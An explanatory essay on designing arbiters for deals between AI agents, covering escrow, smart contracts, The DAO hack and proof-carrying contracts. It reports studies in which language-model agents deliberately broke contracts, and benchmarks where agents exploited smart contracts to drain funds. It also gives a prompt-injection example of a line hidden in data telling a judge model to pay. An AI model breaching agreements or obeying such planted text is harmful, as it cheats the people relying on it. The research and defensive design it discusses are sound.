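# Should the arbiters of agreements between AI agents be intelligent or deliberately simple?

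## What an arbiter does and what makes one simple or intelligent

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation. Agents write software, answer customers and buy things, and they increasingly make deals with other agents. When two agents make an agreement, something has to hold the money, establish whether each side did what it promised, and act on the answer. This is the arbiter, which can be a program, a sealed device, an AI model or a human being. The two agents are the parties, and the people or firms they act for are the principals.

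Designers can give an arbiter a great deal of intelligence or almost none. A fixed-rule arbiter applies rules written in advance and exercises no judgement. A judging arbiter, usually a language model, interprets the terms and weighs evidence. The better choice for two agents depends on what goes wrong when they have no arbiter.

### Why neither side wants to move first

Suppose agent A agrees to pay agent B $10,000 for a dataset of a million customer records, with duplicates removed and errors corrected. The clean data are worth $14,000 to A's principal, and the work costs B's principal $6,000, so the sale leaves each side $4,000 better off. But if A pays first, B can keep the money and skip the work. If B delivers first, A can keep the data and refuse to pay. Even if A returned the data, B couldn't be sure A hadn't kept a copy, since making one takes only a second.

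| | B delivers | B does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A +$4,000, B +$4,000 | A −$10,000, B +$10,000 |
| A does not pay | A +$14,000, B −$6,000 | A $0, B $0 |

A does better by not paying and B does better by not delivering, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two agents that reason it through will not trade, and they forgo $8,000 in combined gains. Neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe, which is called the commitment problem. Better communication would not help, since both already know everything in the table.

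People get around this problem with reputation and courts, but both work less well on agents. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, observe that promises are only "cheap talk" when they come from agents that someone can start and end at will, because such agents may never acquire the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity depends on. A principal whose agent has cheated can delete it and launch an identical one under a new name. A reputation system therefore needs persistent identities, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, doubt that identity checks can supply them, since bots are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one actor runs many fake identities. Reputation also requires accurate monitoring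 and patient players, according to *Conditional Recall* (2025). And if both sides know which deal will be their last, backward induction applies. Cheating in the final deal has no later consequences, so good conduct in the deal before it earns nothing either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first deal.

AI agents are not legal entities, so A's principal would have to find out who B's principal is and sue them instead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company, possibly through an intermediary that discloses the name only when legal action requires it. The law is much more effective where such a link exists, and it may well be enough for a large contract between two known companies. It is a poor guarantee for a $10,000 sale that two strangers' agents conclude in seconds. *Risks and Controls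 for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that high-value agreements name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods, but notes that this allows a remedy "only at human speed".

One could also try to bind the agent itself, for example by changing its weights so that it takes the promised action, but Chan and colleagues point out that the user can then simply shut the agent down. Game theorists have proposed a "program game", in which each agent submits a program to act for it, and the programs inspect or simulate one another before they play. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) include this in a survey of commitment mechanisms, alongside legal contracts and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them when coded conditions are met). *Conditional Recall* warns that program games fail when nobody can inspect the code fully or when someone can modify it afterwards.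 Both are likely with a language model, whose behavior nobody can yet reliably predict from its weights.

### How agents behave when nothing binds them

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) measured how often language-model agents keep a contract that no arbiter enforces. In their test suite, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds, then carry out their agreement over six payment weeks alternating with five production weeks. The caterer has to buy ingredients for the customer's meals, and in the harder versions prices jump, food spoils and deliveries arrive short. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated in every pairing and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

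To test how well models keep contracts separately from how they make them, the researchers then generated 180 contracts and ran 4,860 games on them with programmed counterparties. The most revealing counterparty kept the contract for as long as the other side did. GPT-5.6-Sol, as customer, broke the contract in 90% of games against it, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Among the suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 41.7% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16.1%. A program designed to comply failed to do so in 2.8%.

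Difficulty does not explain the gap, because breach stayed frequent even as the chance of being able to satisfy the terms rose from 55% to 95%. A preliminary reading of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. Breaching also brought higher utility, with GPT-5.6-Sol averaging 366 as customer and the compliant program averaging 344.

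These figures don't predict how agents will behave in commerce, because the prompts told the models only to maximise utility, and the game gave them no way to renegotiate and no one to complain to. When Sajja and Zimmermann added instructions not to break the contract first, or told the agents of institutional incentives such as repeated dealings, breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though utility often fell substantially too. This is limited reassurance for A, because A cannot see B's prompt, and B's principal gains from leaving the instruction out.

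### What an escrow has to get right

An arbiter could hold A's $10,000 in escrow, keeping the money as a third party until agreed conditions are met. A could then no longer take the data and keep the cash, and B would know that the cash exists. GPT-5.6-Sol, which tended to withhold the final payment, would no longer control it. The outcome would then depend on how well the arbiter tells good work from bad.

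Write p for the probability that it releases the money when the dataset is good, and q for the probability that it releases the money when B has sent junk. Honest work earns B $10,000 × p − $6,000 on average. Junk costs nothing to produce and earns $10,000 × q. B therefore prefers honest work only if

p − q > 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6.

In general, the gap between the two probabilities, p − q, must exceed the cost of the work divided by its price. An arbiter that always pays is as useless as one that never pays, because the gap is zero in both cases. An attack that raises q narrows the gap just as a bug that lowers p does.

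If B also deposits $10,000 and loses it whenever the arbiter rejects the work, the required gap halves to 0.3, so a cruder arbiter can deter cheating. But an honest B can now lose its deposit if the arbiter wrongly rejects its work, so it will take the job only if p is at least 0.8, up from 0.6. A deposit can also give a supplier a reason to keep delivering when the job becomes unprofitable. In ContractSim, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered faithfully until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then stopped. Escrow of the price would have returned the customer's money but given the supplier no reason to continue.

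### Four jobs that need not go together

The word "arbiter" covers four jobs. Someone or something must hold the assets, find the facts, interpret the terms, and impose the result. Each job can be done with or without judgement.

| Job | Without judgement | With judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Holding assets | A program that can pay only A or B | An AI model that controls the account |
| Finding facts | A script counts rows and exact duplicates | A model reads a sample of records and checks whether they make sense |
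| Interpreting terms | "Clean" means that the script passes | A model decides what "clean" meant in this deal |
| Imposing the result | Full payment or full refund | Part payment, three more days, or an order to redo one column |

An arbiter can combine a model's judgement with mechanical execution. Wyse and colleagues built several such arbiters for a board game in which players need each other's coloured chips to cross the squares. In one version, the players bargain in words before the game and a judge model turns the bargain into a structured record. Once both players accept the record, a program executes it. In another version, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and rules on whether the bargain covers the move. If it does, the program transfers the chip.

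Similar mixtures appear in commercial designs. Some escrow systems for agents hold the money in a smart contract and pay an evaluator, often an AI agent, to judge whether the delivered work merits payment. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents, can run either a rule or a model.

Where an arbiter uses judgement probably matters as much as how much judgement it uses. If a program holds the $10,000 and can send it only to A's account or B's, the worst a deceived judge can do is pay the wrong party. If the judge controls the account, a clever enough message might get it to send the money to a stranger.

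### What the contract leaves out

Agreements need a judge because the parties cannot write down in advance what should follow in every situation and rely on a script to recognise each one. In Hart (2017), *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on the subject, describes real contracts as poorly worded, ambiguous and silent on important things. Such contracts are incomplete, so he asks "who has the right to decide about the missing things?"

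Hart gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine may deliver high-ash coal, which costs less to dig but more to burn. Because the plant has no other supplier, the mine can demand a high price to switch to low-ash coal. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A power company that foresees this problem may decide not to build next to the mine, even though that is the cheapest place to build.

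The dataset sale could also raise a question that its agreement doesn't answer. Suppose B discovers that 8% of the records concern people who have asked for their data to be erased. Should B delete them and deliver fewer rows than it promised? If the agreement doesn't cover this, a fixed-rule arbiter still produces an outcome, but in effect it leaves the decision to one of the parties. An escrow that pays whenever the script passes lets B decide, within the limits of what the script tests. An escrow that refunds the payment unless A approves lets A decide. A judging arbiter decides for itself whether B should delete the records.

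This matters before any dispute arises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to their prize, works through a case in which the parties cannot contract on effort or results and split the value of the work equally once it exists. If effort a produces value b(a) at cost c(a), the worker chooses a to maximise b(a)/2 − c(a), although the two together would gain most from maximising b(a) − c(a). B therefore stops cleaning when another hour adds only twice its cost in value to A, when it should continue until the added value has fallen to the cost.

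In the theory, giving an outsider the right to decide makes things worse, because an outsider who can deny both parties the use of an asset can hold up both. This result applies to an owner who bargains for a share, not to a judge who is paid a flat fee and cannot bargain. But it does show why discretion and bribery should be discussed together.

A dispute can be hard to settle because the agreement doesn't cover the issue or because the arbiter lacks proof. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences distinguishes what the parties can observe from what a third party such as a judge can verify. A may train a model on the delivered data, get bad results, and know that the labels are wrong. The arbiter sees only A's complaint, which A would also make if it just wanted its money back. A judging arbiter can verify somewhat more than a simple one, because it can use evidence that is too messy for a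 script. It can read five thousand records and notice that the postcodes do not match the cities, which a row counter would miss. But intelligence does little when there is no evidence. If B promised to keep no copy of the data, for example, no amount of reading will reveal whether it kept one.

Sajja and Zimmermann define incompleteness precisely. They treat a contract as a constraint on everything the parties do over time, and a pair of strategies complies if it satisfies that constraint with high probability. A contract can then be incomplete because several courses of action comply and nothing determines which to take, or because no action complies in some circumstances. In their negotiations, the models left out all contingency clauses, such as terms for what happens if a delivery falls short. The contracts still scored 93.8% on the paper's measure of completeness, but little unexpected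 can happen in a catering game with three dishes. In more open dealings, omitting these clauses would presumably leave an arbiter with many more gaps to fill.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules, such as "do not exceed 90 km/h", and standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to apply, both for the adjudicator and for the people who must predict the adjudicator's decision before they act. So rules suit situations that recur often, because the work of drafting them is done once for many cases.

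The figures in this example of the dataset sale are invented but plausible. A full specification with a test script costs $2,000 to write and $1 per run. The phrase "cleaned to a professional standard" costs $50 to agree on and $60 each time someone has to judge it. Over n sales the rule costs 2,000 + n dollars and the standard 50 + 60n, so the rule is cheaper from the 34th sale on. If a language model lowers the cost of a judgement to $5, the rule is cheaper only from the 488th sale on. But language models can draft specifications too, and if the cost of drafting also falls to $100, the rule is cheaper from the 13th sale on. Whether cheaper AI favours rules or judging arbiters therefore depends on whether the cost of drafting or the cost of judgement falls faster.

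Kaplow also separates timing from complexity, since a rule can be very intricate and a standard can be only three words long. Similarly, a smart contract of ten thousand lines is a fixed-rule arbiter, even though hardly anyone who relies on it will have understood it. "Simple" here means that the arbiter exercises no judgement. Whether the parties can in practice inspect it is a separate question.

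### Four tests for any arbiter

Exploitability is how easily a party can get a verdict it does not deserve, whether by gaming the wording of a rule, using a bug, forging evidence or persuading a judge. In the terms used above, it is how easily B can raise q or A can lower p.

Flexibility covers the range of agreements an arbiter can handle and whether the parties can change the terms partway through. Chan and colleagues see a lack of flexibility as the main limit of smart contracts. An agreement about a building may depend on how the building looks, which a smart contract cannot assess without a reliable digital source for such facts (an oracle, in blockchain terms).

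A novel dispute is one that nobody foresaw, like the erasure requests. The test is whether the $10,000 goes to one side by default, stays locked, or is paid out according to someone's reasoned decision.

Collusion is a secret arrangement in which the arbiter favours one party in return for a benefit. It differs from exploitation in that the arbiter, or whoever runs it, knowingly takes part. Sun and colleagues criticise research on cooperative AI for simply assuming that the mediator can be trusted. They argue that a mediator that certifies which program an agent is running can take bribes without risk, because no single agent can prove the cheating.

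Fixed rules don't fully protect the parties, because whoever operates them can still cheat. The rule in a second-price auction is simply that the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. But if the bids are $100 and $60, an auctioneer who sees them first can add a false bid of $99, and the winner will pay $39 too much without being able to tell. Operators who decide the order of transactions on a blockchain have a similar advantage, and Sun and colleagues describe how they use it to trade just ahead of other people.

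### The opening case for each side

One argument for a simple arbiter is that the parties can examine it before they sign. Both can read the script, or have their own models read it, and run it on test files. B can also run it on the finished dataset to learn whether it will be paid before handing anything over. The arbiter's answer does not depend on who is asking or how well they argue. This may matter more as agents improve, because a judge has to withstand the most persuasive party that ever appears before it, while a correct rule is not affected by persuasion and only has to stay correct. Chan and colleagues expect software-based devices to be more fruitful in the short term, partly because it is unclear how reliably language-model agents respond to the legal threats and social norms that make people keep their agreements.

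The case for an intelligent arbiter is that a script can follow its rule exactly and still reach the wrong result. If B fills every empty field with invented but plausible values, the file has a million rows, no duplicates and no blanks, and the script releases $10,000 for data that are worse than before. If A's server refuses the upload on the last evening and B delivers by another route an hour late, the script refunds A even though A now has the data. An arbiter that knows what the sale was for gets both cases right. B also has less reason to search for gaps in the wording if it expects the arbiter to look at the substance. And an intelligent arbiter allows sales that no script could cover, such as data cleaned "to the quality of the attached sample".

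A judge can apply the purpose of a deal only by reading what the parties submit, and whatever it reads can also influence it. One risk is prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose B hides a line in the customer comments stating that the data have passed inspection and payment is due. A language model might then pay, whereas a row counter would count the line as one more comment.

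## Smart contracts: The DAO and attackers with AI

A hidden message can't influence a program that only counts rows, but the program may contain a mistake that an attacker can exploit. Smart contracts have a long public record of such mistakes because they hold money and anyone can read their code.

### How the contract holds and releases the money

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together. Each has a copy, and all of them add new entries in batches (blocks) under the same rules, so no single operator can change a balance. A smart contract is an account on this ledger that a program controls. The sale of the cleaned dataset could run like this:

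1. A and B agree on a program that names their two accounts, the price, the deadline and the condition for payment. Once it is on the blockchain, neither can alter it unless the program itself provides a way.
2. A sends $10,000 to the contract. B can see on the ledger that the money is there and that A can't withdraw it before the deadline.
3. B cleans the data, encrypts the file and sends it to A directly, because a million records are too bulky for a ledger that thousands of computers copy. B also registers a hash of the decryption key with the contract. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one.
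4. B submits the key. The contract computes its hash, finds that it matches and pays B. The key is now on the public ledger, where A reads it and opens the file.
5. If the deadline passes and B has submitted no key, A can call a refund function and get the money back.

Neither agent has to trust the other with both the money and the key. The contract can enforce the deadline because every block has a timestamp, and it can compare hashes because that is arithmetic. But a matching hash proves only that B revealed the key it had registered, so the file could still contain a million rows of random text.

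Nobody can know the hash of the cleaned dataset until B has cleaned it, and then A has only B's word that this is the file A wanted. A hash would help if A were buying an exact copy of an existing file. Even counting rows and duplicates would be too much work to do on the ledger, so someone has to run the script elsewhere and either report the result or supply a proof that it ran correctly. To check anything else, the contract needs an oracle, and some oracles let token holders vote on the answer.

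In exchange, the parties get finality. In *Bot Contracts*, Gerhardt and Thaw (2020) compare a smart contract to two friends agreeing to press the button that unlocks a car. Pressing it again may lock the car, but it doesn't undo the first unlocking. They conclude that no person or court can reverse the transaction once it is in motion, even if one side obtained it by fraud. If A's principal could find B's principal, a court could still order B's principal to repay the money, but the original entry would stay on the ledger.

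Four years earlier, though, a large group of people had reversed the effects of a smart contract.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund without managers. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. Investors bought tokens and used them to vote on which projects to finance, and a smart contract held the money and carried out their decisions. Between April 30 and May 28, 2016, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. By late May, people were worried about weaknesses in its code.

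Members could leave the fund by moving their share of the ether into a new one, a "child DAO". On June 17 someone exploited a flaw in this exit function. Ethereum's co-founder explained the same day that the attacker could collect ether many times in a single transaction (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*). The designers had intended each member to withdraw their share only once, but the code didn't enforce this. Brave New Coin puts the loss at 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund. A month later, AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), an investor's blog post, valued it at roughly $40 million. The child DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, so it remained there, publicly visible, while people argued about it.

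Every machine on the network had run the program correctly, and nobody had forged a signature or broken into a computer. The DAO's published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in words. On a strict reading, then, the code was the agreement, and it allowed what the attacker did. A week after the attack, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) described a community that disagreed about the remedy and about whether there was "even a problem to fix in the first place".

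The obvious weakness of the strict reading is that hardly anyone would have paid into a fund knowing that one member could take other members' money. The code was a faulty record of what the investors had agreed to. But defenders of the strict reading had a serious point too. If others can set a contract aside whenever its result looks unfair, its users have to rely on those people's sense of fairness, which the users had hoped to avoid.

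A group of well-meaning hackers who called themselves Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016) and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change in the ledger's rules that splits the network unless every operator adopts it. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, that "no decision is the right one" and that no single entity could make it. The foundation turned to the community. In an online poll that weighted votes by the ether behind them, 87% favoured the fork at the last count reported in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

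The fork took place on July 20. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that an "irregular state change" had moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where The DAO's token holders could reclaim it. The ether came from the attacker's contract and from the one the rescuers had filled. The new version of the software wrote this transfer into the ledger without any contract triggering it. Roughly 85% of miners, the operators who add new blocks, ran that version.

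Some operators rejected the fork and kept the original ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, with a declaration that "the blockchain represents absolute truth". The attacker still had the ether on that ledger. The foundation put its resources behind the forked chain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) justified this by citing the vote and the number of applications that had moved to that chain. Whether the theft had been reversed depended on which ledger a person chose to treat as real.

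### The people above the program

So people could overrule the supposedly final arbiter. Gerhardt and Thaw are right that nobody can order a contract to give money back if its code contains no such function. But the operators of a blockchain can agree to keep a different ledger, and in 2016 most of them did. They acted like an arbiter that uses judgment, asking what the fund had been for and settling a dispute that its rules had not anticipated.

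It was crude arbitration. No rule fixed in advance who would decide or by what standard. People who had lost money in The DAO could vote to get it back, using any other ether they owned. The remedy took 33 days, and it was possible only because the ether was trapped in the child DAO and the sum was large enough to matter to people across the whole network.

Nobody will fork a blockchain for A and B over $10,000, so if a bug sends A's money to the wrong account, the money is gone. In practice, the fixed-rule arbiter's decisions are much more final for small users than they were for The DAO's investors.

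### What attackers with AI can take

The DAO's attacker had to find a flaw that many other readers had missed and then build a working attack. Language models can now do both. In a 2025 project of Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested this with SCONE-bench, a collection of smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent received a contract's code and had 60 minutes to take money from it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts, counting the best of eight attempts.

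Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts attacked after that data ended. They also gave two models 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test with 12 exploits reported since the start of that year.

| Contracts | Models | Exploited | Simulated takings |
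|---|---|---|---|
| 405 attacked in 2020–2025 | Ten models together | 207 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| 34 attacked after training data ended | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together | 19 (56%) | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 with no known flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2 | $3,694 |
| 12 attacked in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 (100%) | $35 million |

The dollar totals depend heavily on a few rich targets. Two contracts made up 92% of the $4.6 million, and takings rose with the amount of money a contract held but had no meaningful link to its complexity. Even so, Xiao and colleagues found that the best models' takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, though they expected this growth to level off. In the 2026 update, the doubling time for Anthropic's newer models was 0.7 months. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely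 available within 6 to 12 months, a range that began in November 2026.

The test on new contracts is the most relevant to A and B, because their escrow would also be new code with no known flaw. GPT-5 scanned all 2,849 contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each. The two flaws it found yielded an average of $1,847 each, for a profit of $109 per flaw. That profit is small, but the targets were small too. If the same share of $10,000 escrows had a flaw that let an attacker take the whole deposit, each $1.22 scan would return about $7 on average.

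Defenders may also have little time to act. One of the two flaws was in a contract whose anonymous developer the researchers could find no way to contact. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) tests how well AI agents attack and defend smart contracts. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm took 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits and gave agents three tasks: find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, and drain the funds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on draining the funds, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The defensive scores were lower. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that, at the benchmark's launch, GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5% of the flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for finding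 them, at 45.6%.

OpenAI suggests the difference arises because an attacking agent has an explicit goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, while an auditing agent sometimes finds one problem and stops. The exact scores deserve some caution. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed the benchmark and judged at least four of its "high severity" flaws impossible to exploit in practice. OpenAI also notes that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the test. But scrutiny doesn't guarantee safety. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, through an error in how it rounded numbers.

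These results weaken the argument that a simple arbiter is safer because both parties can inspect it before they sign. Inspection protects A only if A's model reads code about as well as B's. If B's stronger model finds a flaw in the draft that A's model misses, B has an incentive to sign. B could even propose the flawed wording, and A would struggle to tell this from an honest mistake. The contract would pay B automatically, whereas a language model acting as judge might detect that B was claiming money it hadn't earned.

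A short-lived escrow has some protection that The DAO lacked. It holds one payment for perhaps a week, so an attacker has to find it and work out the flaw before the money leaves. A permanent fund must withstand every model released in the years it stays open. Much of this advantage disappears if thousands of agents copy the same escrow template. On one SCONE-bench problem, Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, compared with GPT-5's $1.12 million, because Opus also attacked other contracts with the same weakness.

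### What a proof can and cannot guarantee

A and B can scan their own contract for the same $1.22, but if the scan finds nothing, the contract may still have flaws. Formal verification gives stronger assurance because it proves that a stated property holds for every input the proof covers, whereas testing runs the program on only some inputs. Someone writes the property in a mathematical language, someone constructs the proof, and a small program checks each step.

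A and B might want proofs that the escrow contract can pay only their two accounts, that it never pays out more than it received, and that one of them can always release the money after the deadline. A proof that no member of The DAO could withdraw more than one share would have ruled out the theft, whatever method the attacker tried. It would also hold against more capable AI attackers in the future, although they may find a place where the real blockchain differs from the proof's description of it.

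Such proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases it first had to repair bugs. Many of the properties are narrow, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a certain size, and the libraries are not smart contracts. But an escrow contract can be very short, so proving its main properties should take comparatively little work. A proof also gives the defender an explicit goal and a clear signal of success, which OpenAI thinks help attackers.

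The difficulty then moves to the specification, the statement of what the program should do. Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness* gives an example. In 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification wouldn't have prevented the false alarm if nobody had thought to mention the moon in the specification. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cites the essay in proposing that a small program check a proof of each action an agent takes.

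In the dataset sale, even a perfectly verified contract would pay B for invented values if its specification covered only rows, duplicates and blanks. Verification removes the part of q in the escrow calculation that comes from bugs, but not the part that comes from a bad rule. It also makes the rule easier to discuss, because A's principal can read a page of properties more easily than the program that satisfies them, though A still has to notice what is missing from the page.

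### Agents that write their own contracts

No one will hire a programmer and an auditor for a $10,000 sale, so the agents would probably have to write the contract themselves. A short exploratory project funded by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, investigated whether they can. It ran between December 2025 and February 2026, as one of several that preceded a nearly £50 million programme on trust between agents (ARIA's *Scaling Trust*). Samuele Marro, who led the project with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa, says in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that agents can negotiate useful agreements in seconds and enforce them as smart contracts, and that the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined".

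That is too strong given SCONE-bench, at least for code that nobody has verified. In *Light and Shadows of Smart Contract Development with LLMs*, Napoli, Romani and colleagues found high-impact vulnerabilities across all the smart contracts their models generated, and the models did worse as the legal agreements became more complex.

The three researchers also co-wrote *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges ARIA's funding and measures what agents gain from such contracts. In the experiment, agents negotiated a contract in ordinary language and ratified it by majority vote. A separate coding agent then translated the text into a Python program, which enforced it automatically. The program ran in an isolated test environment, not on a blockchain, so the experiment covers the contracts' content but not attacks on the code.

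In one set of games, each player chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. The contract could respond only to the first choice because the second was hidden from it. Agents told to maximise their own payoff scored 0% on joint welfare in a prisoner's dilemma without a contract, 10.4% with an unenforced prose contract and 38.9% with enforced code. Under the code, the agents cooperated 82% of the time, but the welfare score stayed low because they cut their effort instead. Removing the hidden choice of effort eliminated most of the loss.

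In the second experiment, a fishing game, several agents shared a pond and could agree on catch limits. Enforced code did worse than unenforced prose. When fish regrew at a known rate, prose raised the group's total gain by about 32 points compared with having no contract, while code lowered it by about 28. Agents tended to write limits that were far too cautious and then leave them in place. When the code in force was provably inefficient, they renegotiated in only 12.2% of rounds. A strict arbiter makes a bad rule more harmful because the agents can't sensibly ignore it.

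Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem about why contracts fall short. Divide all the situations that might arise into groups, so that the contract can tell which group the parties are in but can't distinguish situations within it. A group is "incontractible" if no single course of action is best in all of its situations. Let W* be the highest total welfare possible in a situation, and W(M) the highest that self-interested parties can reach in equilibrium under contract M. The average loss is then

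Δ(M) = E[W* − W(M)].

The theorem states that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every available contract, provided that each contract leaves a positive probability of situations in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The result depends mostly on this assumption, and the proof from it is short. The assumption fails where a contract can cover everything that matters, as the paper acknowledges, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often real agreements satisfy it.

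The dataset sale could easily do so. Some empty fields have true values that B could look up with an hour's work, and others have no recoverable value and should stay empty. A script that checks only whether a field is empty can't tell these cases apart. If it rejects empty fields, B will invent values for the second kind, and if it accepts them, B won't bother to look up the first. An arbiter that could research a sample of the fields would distinguish situations more finely and lose less, though it couldn't see all of B's effort either.

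The paper's remedy is to change the agents' instructions. Agents told to maximise the group's payoff scored 99.5% in the prisoner's dilemma without any contract. But a single selfish agent can exploit such a group, and A has no good way of checking B's instructions, so A and B still need an arbiter that can handle cases their code doesn't cover.

### Code, prose and a human arbitrator

The paper did not measure whether the Python programs matched the agreements they came from. To handle such mismatches, it points to the Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996. The parties write a binding agreement in ordinary language, and a program carries out as much of it as it can. If the two conflict, a court goes by the prose, whereas The DAO's terms had given precedence to the code. In 2026, the cryptocurrency news site Unchained reported a claim by two companies, ClawBank and Shodai,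 that a pair of incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract.

A split contract divides the work in a similar way and adds a human who settles disputes. The idea comes from AMIX, an early online marketplace for information whose contracting system Chip Morningstar helped to build. In a seminar that the Foresight Institute summarised, Morningstar gave the example of commissioning a marketing study. Software can deliver the files, transfer the payment and check the delivery date. It can't judge whether the study is any good, so that part of the agreement stays in prose. When a dispute needed a mediator, AMIX hired a professional, handed over the record of the negotiation, and let the mediator decide.

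For A and B, the code would hold the $10,000 and pay B three days after delivery unless A objected. If A objected, the code would freeze the money until an arbitrator, whom both had accepted in advance, read the prose and the file and divided the sum between them. Because the code could pay only A or B, even a bribed arbitrator couldn't take the money.

The default matters a lot here. Morningstar said AMIX could set payments to go through if the customer did nothing, which protected suppliers from clients who stopped responding. But the same default would pay B for sending junk to an agent whose principal had already shut it down. If the default were a refund instead, A could keep the data and get its money back by staying silent.

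Human judgement is also expensive for a sale of this size. Suppose an arbitrator charges $500 and the parties dispute one sale in twenty. The average cost is only $25 per sale, but a party that must pay half the fee even if it wins would rather concede $200 than pay $250 to fight, so A could object to good work to get a discount. Making the loser pay the whole fee discourages this, as long as the arbitrator is usually right. Few AMIX disputes reached a mediator. Morningstar attributed this to the negotiated terms, which already specified what should happen in the most common kinds of failure.

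## Proof-carrying contracts: a small checker with an appointed AI expert

A $500 arbitrator costs too much for most small sales, and a program on a blockchain can check little beyond deadlines and hashes. In October 2026 Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi proposed an arbiter that applies fixed rules to a much wider range of actions, including making payments, making bookings and sending documents. In their framework, *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, every action an agent requests must come with a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Where the contract needs a judgement that no formula can express, the parties appoint an AI model in advance to make it.

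### Why checking is easier than finding

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by trying one prime after another takes 169 attempts, but confirming the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Finding the right steps can take ingenuity and a long search, but a checker only compares each step with a fixed set of rules, which it can do without understanding the argument as a whole.

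In a proof-carrying contract, the agent searches for plans and for proofs that justify them. The agent can be highly intelligent and entirely dishonest, because the authority to act lies with the Airlock, which checks the proofs and needs no intelligence. A more capable agent can justify more elaborate plans, but its proofs must meet the same standard.

Because the Airlock only has to check whether the proofs it receives are valid, contracts can also include clauses that no program could apply by itself. No general procedure can determine whether any given mathematical statement is true, so a program that had to decide every request alone would need simple rules or would have to refuse some safe requests.

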